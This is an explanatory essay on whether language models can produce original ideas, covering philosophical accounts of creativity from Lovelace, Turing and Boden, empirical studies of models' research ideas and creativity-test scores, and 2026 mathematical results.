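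The Dallas experiment doesn't rule this out. "Dallas" might call up "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" might together call up "Austin", without the model treating anything as a reason. A new knights-and-knaves puzzle is harder to explain this way, because nothing associates the name "Ana" with lying, and whether she is a knave depends entirely on what follows from the islanders' statements.

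## What makes an idea original?

A model could solve a new puzzle by reasoning without ever having an original idea. The mathematician Ada Lovelace raised this doubt in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Whether the same is true of language models depends on what counts as originating something and whether it matters how the result was produced.

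### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Lovelace expected the engine to evaluate formulas that nobody had worked out, perhaps including some too long for anyone to work out accurately. But someone would have to tell it which steps to take, so in her view it could only help us use what we already knew.

Turing accepted that the machines Lovelace knew about gave her no reason to believe a machine could be original, but he didn't think this ruled it out. He asked who can be certain that his own "original work" wasn't just the growth of a seed that teaching had planted in him. It is therefore unfair to require a machine's ideas to be independent of what it has learned unless people's ideas can meet the same requirement, though this doesn't show that a machine can be original.

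A variant of the objection is that machines can never surprise us. Turing replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He also thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. If that were true, geometry would have held no surprises once somebody had written down the axioms. But surprise alone is weak evidence of originality. Turing had a small program that took one number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output, yet nobody would call those numbers original ideas.

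Turing's remarks about learning machines answer Lovelace more directly. He expected the teacher of such a machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which makes it strange to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Language models fit this description well. Nobody told Claude how to add 36 and 59, and researchers had to look inside the model to find out how it does it.

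Turing also compared minds to nuclear piles. In most minds, he thought, an idea produces less than one new idea on average. If the average is a half, one idea leads to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or one further idea in total, and the process dies out. In a few minds the average is above one, and a single idea can grow into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could work this way. The number of ideas can't be the only test of originality, though, because a program that keeps adding 1 to the last number also never runs out of new results.

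### New, useful and surprising

The standard definition of creativity in psychology, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012, requires both originality and effectiveness. People who ask whether a model can have original ideas usually have both in mind, since anyone can produce new sentences by choosing words at random.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden adds a third requirement, saying that a creative idea must be "new, surprising, and valuable". She points out that people disagree about value, so many arguments about whether something is creative are really about whether it is valuable.

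The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2016), in *Defining Creativity*, turns three similar requirements into a formula for how creative an idea is for the person who has it:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the initial probability that the person has the idea, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. Suppose a chemist had a 10% chance of thinking of a certain catalyst, which turns out to be excellent (u = 0.9). If she had only a faint hunch that it would work (v = 0.2), the idea scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. If she was almost sure (v = 0.9), it scores about 0.08. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an idea scores zero if any of them is zero. Simonton (2021) gives the example of a bank safe made of soap bubbles, which is highly original but useless.

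In the formula, p is the probability of an idea, so we can't read it off the probabilities a language model gives to tokens, which are probabilities of wordings. If a model gives each of 20 successive tokens a probability of a half, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million, even if it only means that Paris is in France. To find p, we would have to add up the probabilities of every way of expressing the idea.

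### New to whom?

Boden calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if nobody has had it before. In *Macbeth*, Shakespeare describes sleep as knitting up a ravelled sleeve. If a twelve-year-old who had never read the play made the same comparison, we would think it imaginative, although Shakespeare made it first. Boden adds that we might be less impressed if an adult had been steering the conversation and already mentioned some of the key ideas. The same goes for a model whose user has put the key ideas into the prompt.

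The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of Newton, whose invention of calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's explanation is that creativity depends on whether the creator copied the idea, and Newton hadn't copied his from Leibniz.

Users often can't tell whether a language model has copied an idea. Its training text almost certainly includes *Macbeth*, so it can't repeat the girl's achievement by making the same comparison. If it produces a proof that appeared in an obscure journal, it may have found the proof independently or learned it from the journal, and users usually can't search the training text to find out. Boden considers P-creativity more important for psychologists who study people, because they want to know how someone came up with a thought that was new to that person. But for a language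 model, an idea that is new to history is better evidence of originality, because the model can't have copied it whole.

### Three kinds of creativity

Boden also distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Two of them involve a "conceptual space", her term for a structured style of thinking, such as a type of painting or a theory in chemistry. The table adds examples from Descartes and Morley to Boden's own.

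| Kind of creativity | What the creator does | In mathematics | In the arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinational | Combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | Descartes brought algebra into geometry, so that an equation such as x² + y² = 1 describes a circle | Shakespeare compares sleep to knitting |
| Exploratory | Finds something new within an existing style or theory | In 1899, Frank Morley discovered that if you divide each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, neighbouring dividing lines meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle | Dickens piles up adjectives to describe Scrooge, as English grammar always allowed |
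| Transformational | Changes the rules of the style or theory | Lobachevsky dropped Euclid's fifth axiom, which allows only one parallel to a line through a given point | Schoenberg dropped the rule that music should return to its home key |

The boundaries aren't sharp. Descartes combined two familiar subjects, but he also changed how mathematicians did geometry. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) accepts that even a trivial change to the rules makes new things possible, so someone has to judge whether a change is deep enough to count as a transformation. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins has argued that transformation is a kind of exploration, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden replies that only transformation changes any of the rules of a style.

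Transformation is the most dramatic kind of creativity, but Boden says that professional artists and scientists mostly explore, and that even Mozart did. So a sceptic who accepts that a model can explore accepts that it can do most of what creative professionals do.

An idea's originality also depends on who asked the question it answers. The BACON programs, begun in the 1970s, rediscovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from data. Boden objects that their programmers had designed them to look for mathematical relationships. The greater achievement of the early physicists was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all.

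### The spilled paint

So far, it has hardly mattered how the creator arrived at the idea, except that copying doesn't count. Many philosophers also set a process condition, which requires the creator to have produced the idea in a particular way. Berys Gaut, for example, imagines that you accidentally knock over paints in a studio and they spill onto a canvas, making a beautiful and original painting. Gaut says you weren't creative, because the painting was purely luck.

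*Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) calls the usual explanation the intentional agency condition, under which creators must act on goals they consciously represent and desire. If so, a language model can be creative only if it is conscious.

The spilled paint example doesn't show that conscious intention is what matters for creativity. You didn't intend to make a picture, but you also had no skill, made no choices and couldn't have done it again. Any of these could explain why you weren't creative. We would need a case in which only conscious intention is missing.

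The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan suggests how something can be unintended without being an accident. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise because of the tuning, although the guitar intends nothing. Langland-Hassan thinks that training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and that experience and genes have tuned the songwriter Neil Young, whose songs may come from his subconscious without being flukes. Someone who thinks originality requires intention could reply that Young at least intends to write a song, even if he doesn't intend this particular one. That is a fair reply, but it weakens the requirement, because the intention to write a song doesn't explain what is original about the one he writes.

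Another argument for the condition is that "creative" is a term of praise. The philosophers Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes argue that we shouldn't praise those who aren't responsible for what they do. They also say that calling a sunset creative would be nonsense. But praise doesn't always imply responsibility. We compliment people on their beautiful voices or their intelligence without supposing that they chose them. People also call some methods of torture creative without meaning to praise them. Pearson and colleagues conclude that "creative" usually expresses approval, which becomes praise when we apply the word to a person.

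Gaut's second case is someone who finds something original and valuable by mechanically trying every available combination. His example is Charles Goodyear, who mixed raw rubber with one material after another before discovering vulcanisation, a way of making rubber more durable. Helliwell notes in *Can AI create with flair* that this may be another case of luck, because by one account Goodyear made the discovery when he dropped a mixture onto a hot surface. Even so, a machine could carry out the kind of search Gaut describes.

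### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues would replace the intentional agency condition with an ability. In their view, a system is creative if it is organised in such a way that it has produced at least one new and valuable thing and could, other things being equal, do so again without relying on chance. An intention is one kind of evidence of this ability. If a sculptor says what she is going to make and then makes it, we have good reason to think she could do it again. Other evidence includes repeated success, an explanation of how she did it, and a change of approach when something goes wrong. None of these is essential. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but she planned it and overcame many obstacles in writing it, so we can be confident she could have written another.

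This account gives the right result for the spilled paint, because if you tripped in the studio every day for a year, you would mostly make a mess. The result would change if you noticed which spills looked good and learned to produce more like them, which also seems right.

Evolution is a harder case. It has repeatedly produced new and useful things, such as eyes and wings, and Pearson and colleagues count it as creative. But they also say that the ability must be "goal-directed", and they contrast AI systems, which have goals before they start, with the blind process of evolution. They can include evolution only if "goal-directed" means something weaker, such as keeping what works and discarding what doesn't. Evolution does this because, although mutations are random, which ones survive isn't. This weaker definition would still exclude the spilled paint.

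A language model passes more easily, as long as its output is new and valuable. It can write one story after another to order, and if a reader complains that a story is dull, it can try a different approach. Pearson and colleagues offer as evidence that AI systems vary their output partly because people's input continually changes the weights. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a language model's weights don't change in ordinary use. Its answers to the same prompt vary mainly because it picks tokens partly at random. Without that randomness, it would give the same answer each time, but the answer would be no less original the first time. The variety also matters little if a thousand answers all tell much the same story. Pearson and colleagues accept that a system that only produces near-copies isn't creative, so whether a language model counts as creative depends on how new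 researchers find its output to be when they measure it.

A machine that searches through every possibility is a harder case for the account. Given unlimited time and a way to recognise good results, it would reliably produce new and valuable things without chance or insight. Like Block's lookup machine, it is a counterexample to a definition but not a plausible explanation of anything real. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with 50 options at each. That makes 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, possible sequences, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 300 million billion years. A system that regularly finds such proofs in a day must be ignoring nearly all the bad options, and doing that well is a large part of what we admire in a good mathematician.

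### Creativity in the product and in the process

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish two kinds of creativity. Functionalist creativity depends on the product, which must be new, valuable and surprising. Ontological creativity depends on the creator and the process that led to the product. They argue that agents built on language models already have functionalist creativity, though not in its highest form, but lack ontological creativity. In their view, intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but on stricter definitions a creative being must also be sentient.

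They accept that an agent's process has some of the right features, since it can produce a solution, evaluate it and try again. But they find three missing: agents have no motivation of their own, what they experience makes no lasting change to the model, and they don't act intentionally.

The first two are doubtful as requirements. Paul MacCready said he invented a prize-winning human-powered aircraft because he needed to pay off his debts, and no one thinks this made the aircraft less inventive. As for lasting traces, a poet who had lost the ability to form new memories could still write an original poem in an afternoon, though she might find it hard to develop a style over many years. The third repeats the intentional agency condition.

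The division is still useful because people want to know different things. A mathematician who wants to know whether a proof contains a new idea can study the proof. Someone deciding whether to admire an idea's creator as an artist or a scientist also has reason to ask how the creator arrived at it.

### Can a model of language change the rules?

Franceschelli and Musolesi say that agents can't yet reach the highest form of functionalist creativity, which is transformation. Their argument is roughly this:

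1. A language model chooses what to do by predicting what is likely to come next, according to a probability model of human language.
2. So it follows the rules it has learned for a domain.
3. Transforming a domain means breaking some of its rules.
4. So a language model can't transform a domain.

Some agents write new tools for themselves, but Franceschelli and Musolesi think that the same limit applies, because the model writes the tools.

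They illustrate the limit with a map that shows the temperature at many points. Estimating the temperature between those points is interpolation, and estimating it beyond the edge of the map is extrapolation. Estimating it high above the ground would be hyperpolation, because height isn't a dimension of the map. They say transformation requires hyperpolation. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simplified expressions, which they classed as closer to extrapolation.

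The step from 1 to 2 confuses the rules of a language with the rules of a domain. "Suppose that two parallels pass through this point" breaks a rule of Euclid's geometry but no rule of English. Human language lets people deny any axiom. The training text also describes how Lobachevsky and Schoenberg each dropped a rule, so a model could learn to try the same thing in other domains. Boden makes the related point that older programs can include rules for changing their other rules. A computer can easily break rules, but it is harder to break one that is worth breaking. In 1991, Karl Sims wrote a graphics program that changed its own rules so freely that its pictures often bore no visible resemblance to the ones they came from, and Boden complained that it couldn't stick to a style.

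A model can also reach an unlikely idea by a series of likely steps, because each prediction depends on what it has already written. Mathematicians had long tried to prove Euclid's fifth axiom by the standard method of assuming it was false and looking for a contradiction. The radical step was to accept the strange results as a geometry in its own right, which was much more likely to occur to someone who had already worked out pages of them than to someone who had just started.

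Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models that fine-tuning has pushed away from human patterns. Developers now routinely train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, so the exception may cover many of the models in dispute. We therefore can't rule out that a model has transformed a domain just because it predicts text, though none of this shows that one has.

They also argue that models can prove theorems from given premises but can't form original premises from what they sense. This is a more serious problem in chemistry than in mathematics, because Lobachevsky didn't get his premise from his senses. Even in the physical sciences, though, a machine can find something its makers didn't put there. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex that used an evolutionary program to develop electronic circuits called oscillators. The program instead produced a primitive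 radio receiver, which picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. The receiver depended partly on a soldering iron somebody had left plugged in. This result refutes the claim that machines can never acquire a new kind of sense by themselves, but it was a fluke, so it isn't evidence of an ability.

We might not recognise a transformation if a model produced one. Franceschelli and Musolesi admit that testing for it may be an unsolvable problem. Aaronson imagines an AI that writes 5,000 songs as good as "Hey Jude" and asks whether it would ever decide to write "A Day in the Life" when nobody had written anything like it. The Beatles succeeded partly because they changed what listeners valued, and we now judge music by standards they helped to set. Listeners might dismiss an AI that aimed at a new standard. Van Gogh sold only one painting in his lifetime, so early rejection doesn't show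 that a work lacks originality.

### Do models only recombine?

A language model writes with a fixed stock of tokens, so in one sense it only recombines what it has read, as people often say. Recombining in this sense can't be enough to make an idea unoriginal, because then nobody would ever have had an original idea in English or in Euclidean geometry. Every English novel recombines 26 letters, and every proof in Euclid's geometry recombines his axioms and rules of inference.

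The claim might instead be that models only combine ideas that people already had, while people sometimes come up with ideas that aren't combinations. Examples of such ideas are surprisingly hard to find, because almost any idea looks like a combination if we divide it into small enough parts. One of Boden's favourite transformations is August Kekulé's discovery that the benzene molecule is a ring, when chemists assumed that such molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Kekulé changed a rule of chemistry, but we could equally say that he combined two familiar ideas, rings and molecules.

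Combining ideas well is harder than the phrase "only combining" suggests. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 450 million pairs, nearly all of them pointless. Shakespeare's comparison of sleep to knitting works because sleep mends a worried mind as knitting mends a sleeve. In 2009, Boden thought combination was the hardest kind of creativity for a computer, because choosing good combinations takes a vast knowledge of the world. One of the best programs at the time, JAPE, made up riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." It relied on joke templates and a network of about 30,000 linked entries. Language models learn from far more text and need no templates, so this obstacle is much smaller now.

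A sceptic who accepts that people also recombine known ideas can still say that models never get as far from those ideas as people do. This could well be true, but testing it requires a way to measure that distance. The sceptic should say which ideas count as known, what counts as a simple recombination of them, and how unlikely a competent person with the same knowledge would have been to think of the result. Otherwise, the sceptic can call any success a recombination after the event.

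Patent offices use a rough measure of originality. An invention must be new and not obvious to a person skilled in the field. According to Boden, an AI program designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that met this standard about 25 years before she wrote. Someone who thinks the chip was unoriginal because it only recombined existing ideas needs a stricter standard, which many human inventors with patents may not meet either.

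## How original are models' research ideas and writing when measured?

Researchers have measured the originality of models' ideas in at least four ways. The results often conflict, partly because an unoriginal idea can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| What researchers do | What a good result shows | How an unoriginal idea could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Ask experts to rate the idea | It is new to the people rating it | They haven't read the source |
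| Search for earlier versions | It is new to the record, as far as the search went | The source is obscure or uses different words |
| Compare it with other answers | It is unlike what models usually produce | It copies a source that models rarely copy |
| Carry it out | It is useful once tried | A borrowed method can work perfectly well |

### Blind ratings of research ideas

In the first large comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, against 49 researchers who study how computers process language. They paid each researcher $300 to write up an idea for a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as reducing bias. The model read related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and ranked the distinct ones by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the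 proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which were the model's.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could be due to chance.

Of the 49 researchers who wrote ideas, 37 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The study therefore compared fairly ordinary human ideas with the ideas the model ranked highest out of thousands of attempts. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to predict which ideas the other half would rank high or low, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes the score of any one idea unreliable,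 but it doesn't explain why the model's ideas scored higher on average.

### What happened when experts tried the ideas

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the first study to carry out. The model had written 24 of these ideas and people had written 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about the results. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

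| Average score (1–10) | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

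The first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some explicitly assumed it would. The second group saw the results and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six of the model's ideas called for people to rate the outputs, but the researchers used cheaper automatic ratings instead. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions.

The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because whether a method is new doesn't depend on whether it works. Reviewers may compare a full paper with earlier work more carefully than a bare idea, or disappointing results may lower every score. Either way, the original ratings didn't measure novelty alone. The study doesn't show how ideas from current models, or ideas about topics other than prompting, would do.

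### Searching for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 research documents written by AI contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents for this study, using the program from the 2024 comparison. Four were examples published with that comparison, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

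A score of 1 meant a document was completely original. A score of 4 meant much of its method came from two or three earlier papers without credit, and 5 meant the method matched one or two papers point by point. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check the high scores, and these authors confirmed a 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure was 36% including cases where the authors couldn't be reached. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

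One of the example proposals from the 2024 comparison described a way to estimate how certain a language model is of its answers. Every step matched a 2023 paper, and that paper's authors agreed. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix". The comparison's reviewers hadn't spotted the overlap.

A reviewer can only compare an idea with work that they remember or can find. The reviewers in 2024 looked for earlier work, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to an existing paper, but they spent only about half an hour on each review. The model was trained on far more text than any of them could have read. Suppose one of its ideas comes from a paper that each reviewer has a 30% chance of recognising. Three independent reviewers will all miss the source 34% of the time (0.7³). If new terminology cuts each reviewer's chance to 15%, they will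 all miss it 61% of the time. A reviewer who misses the source has no reason to rate the idea lower than an original one.

Software didn't reliably detect copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 known papers as new proposals, then tested a checking system in which a model could search an academic database. The system caught 51% of the copies with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% with GPT-4o. Both models recognised about 89% when they were also given the original paper, so the main difficulty was finding it.

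Telling experts to expect plagiarism may have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier paper lowered the score by at least two points, and the 24% figure takes these lower scores into account. A more serious limitation is that the experts didn't search for the sources of human proposals, so we don't know whether people borrow less, or by how much. A score of 4 is also ambiguous, because taking ideas from three papers without credit is bad scholarship, but the combination could still be original in Boden's sense.

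Newer systems get high novelty ratings from experts too. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts gave plans from GPT Deep Research and Gemini 3 Pro an average of 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.17 for plans from systems in which a model reflects on its own drafts. The study suggests that the newer systems plagiarise less. However, it didn't directly check the plans against earlier papers, so the ratings mainly show that the plans were new to the six experts.

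### Models as judges of novelty

Because experts are expensive, many researchers use language models to judge novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested this with research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. They gave models background work that had influenced each paper and had them write five research questions. Model judges tended to prefer the best of the five to the paper's actual question. Human experts preferred the paper's question, and found many of the models' questions narrow or too close to a single source.

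Language models are inconsistent judges of novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six models as judges and found that small changes to the prompt could greatly affect their accuracy, especially on ideas written by models. In *HindSight* (2026), the more novel a model judged an idea to be, the less likely the idea was to match a paper that researchers later published (a correlation of −0.29). The judge may have been rewarding ideas that only sounded novel, though an original idea might also match nothing for years. Ratings from model judges are therefore weak evidence of how original models' ideas are.

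### Creativity tests

Psychologists have a quick test of creativity, the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which words tend to appear near it, and calculates how similar the words are in each of the 45 possible pairs. The score is

100 − 100 × (average similarity)

An average similarity of 0.19 therefore gives a score of 81, which is about what people get.

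The largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but none matched the average of the higher-scoring half of people. GPT-4 at a high temperature averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* also found that people had the advantage among the very highest scores.

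Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, gave the test to 35 models, the largest with 2.4 trillion weights. Larger models did better, but the benefit of extra size shrank as models grew.

People's scores on a creativity test depend partly on how researchers run it. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated an earlier experiment in which people and chatbots suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. The chatbots, which included Google's early Bard, did better on average, but their lead on the best answers disappeared when people had more time and better instructions.

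Among people, scores on the word test are related to other measures of creativity, but this may not be true of models. A program that picked ten nouns at random from a dictionary would probably score well, but we wouldn't expect it to write a good story. Researchers have therefore tested writing too. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared film synopses and haikus by people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using a similar measure that scores how widely the words in a text range in meaning. People scored highest, followed by GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. Zhuo and colleagues had models summarise the plots of 250 real films, which is a poor test of originality because an accurate summary doesn't invent anything. Neither measure shows whether a story is new or worth reading.

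### A thousand good answers

A model could get a high score for one list and still give everyone else the same list. In a version of the test shortened to three words, a model might answer "ocean", "microscope" and "justice", whose three pairs have similarities of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The average is 0.15, so the list scores 85, which is higher than most people score.

Suppose a thousand users take the same test with the model's help. The model gives 900 of them this list and each of the other 100 a different list, and every list scores 85. Each user's answer looks inventive, but two users chosen at random have about an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of having identical lists. A thousand people who each wrote a different list scoring 80 would do worse on the test but produce 1,000 different lists, compared with the model's 101.

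Real models can be almost this repetitive. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists, while the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in only 1.4%. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its lists both more varied and higher-scoring, so repetition doesn't explain high scores.

Asking a model the same question many times also lets us estimate p in Simonton's formula, the initial probability of having an idea. If a model produces an idea in 90% of its answers, then 1 − p is 0.1, and the idea can't score more than 0.1 out of 1 for that model, no matter how much it surprises the user.

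### How alike are different models' answers?

Using several models may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered every request 50 times. A program scored how similar the answers were, with unrelated texts scoring close to 0 and identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

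These numbers are weaker evidence against originality than they seem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to the same request will be similar just because they share a subject and a style. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so subject and style don't explain all of the similarity.

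Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, to a sculptor, appeared in 138. Newer models are still repetitive on this subject, though its answers were among the least varied of the 12 subjects the researchers tried.

People might compare time to a river nearly as often as models do, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus, but neither study measured how often people make it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting answers from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tasks to both people and models, and Neuroscience News reports that they found repetitive answers across the major models, including Gemini, GPT and Llama.

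A better prompt can help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. Franceschelli and Musolesi attribute models' least obvious outputs to careful prompting. If they're right, some of the credit may belong to the user.

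### The range of newer models' research ideas

Research ideas can also look good individually but be too similar as a group. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) used 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they gave summaries of earlier work that had probably inspired it to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas tried to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. People more often tried to explain something, measure it or find out where it fails.

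The individual ideas were often good. For identifying a precise problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 out of 3 and the human papers 2.56, although a model gave these scores. The difference in range may be smaller than it looks, because the models were prompted to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages them to make connections. The human researchers had no such instruction.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using only papers published by the end of 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the new papers' ideas only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. The match doesn't directly measure originality, since an idea that nobody else had might be the most original of all. But in a blind review, experts rated the models' proposals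 below the human papers, especially on their chances of success. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which is evidence that they weren't good ideas that researchers had overlooked.

The human papers had an advantage because researchers tend not to publish ideas that fail. Some of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may underrate the best models available.

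The variety of models' ideas depended heavily on how researchers set the models up. On a diversity scale from 0 to 100%, human papers on machine learning systems scored 85%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% when it chose its own topics, but 53% when Zhong and colleagues assigned topics and let it read other proposals from the same group. With the same help, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81%. Yet its proposals covered only 2.3% of the content of the human ideas, while other human papers covered 13.6%, so making a model's ideas more varied didn't make them much more like the ones researchers chose to pursue.

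## Do the mathematical results of 2026 contain original ideas?

It is hard to tell whether a research proposal is original, because reviewers can easily miss the paper it came from. Mathematics allows a stricter test. If nobody has proved a statement before, a model that proves it can't have copied the whole proof, and a computer can check the proof. The model may still have borrowed the parts, so we also have to ask what was new about how it used them. The test also works only if the problem was still open, and OpenAI got this wrong in October 2025.

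### Ten problems that already had answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of them are still open. On 12 October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. A colleague then posted about ten more problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems.

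Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained, in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". The answers weren't original, but Weil, not the model, had presented them as new. Bubeck's first post had praised the model for searching the literature.

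One way to avoid this mistake is to use problems whose answers nobody has published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own research (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*). After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought that at least five of its model's ten proofs were probably correct. It had also believed the proof of problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind. The model couldn't have looked up the answers, but OpenAI's staff interacted with it during the attempts, so the result isn't the model's work alone.

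Another way is to use famous problems. If hundreds of specialists have worked on a question for decades, it is very unlikely that all of them missed a published answer.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points in a plane. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs. A large square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², most points in a large grid have 16 others at distance √65. If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, you get about 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways do better still, and Erdős reached

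n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong. It found arrangements of n points, for ever larger n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. According to OpenAI (2026), Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had given the general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems as a test, and nobody suggested how to solve this one, though people helped improve the write-up afterwards.

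Nine mathematicians, including Bloom and Sawin, explained the proof and gave their opinions of it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with numbers from more complicated systems called number fields. Sawin shows that the natural approach, taking more and more points from any one number field, leads back to Erdős's bound, so it does not suggest that changing fields could help. The model instead used an infinite sequence of fields of increasing degree, a measure of how complicated they are, and kept the limit on the size of the numbers fixed.

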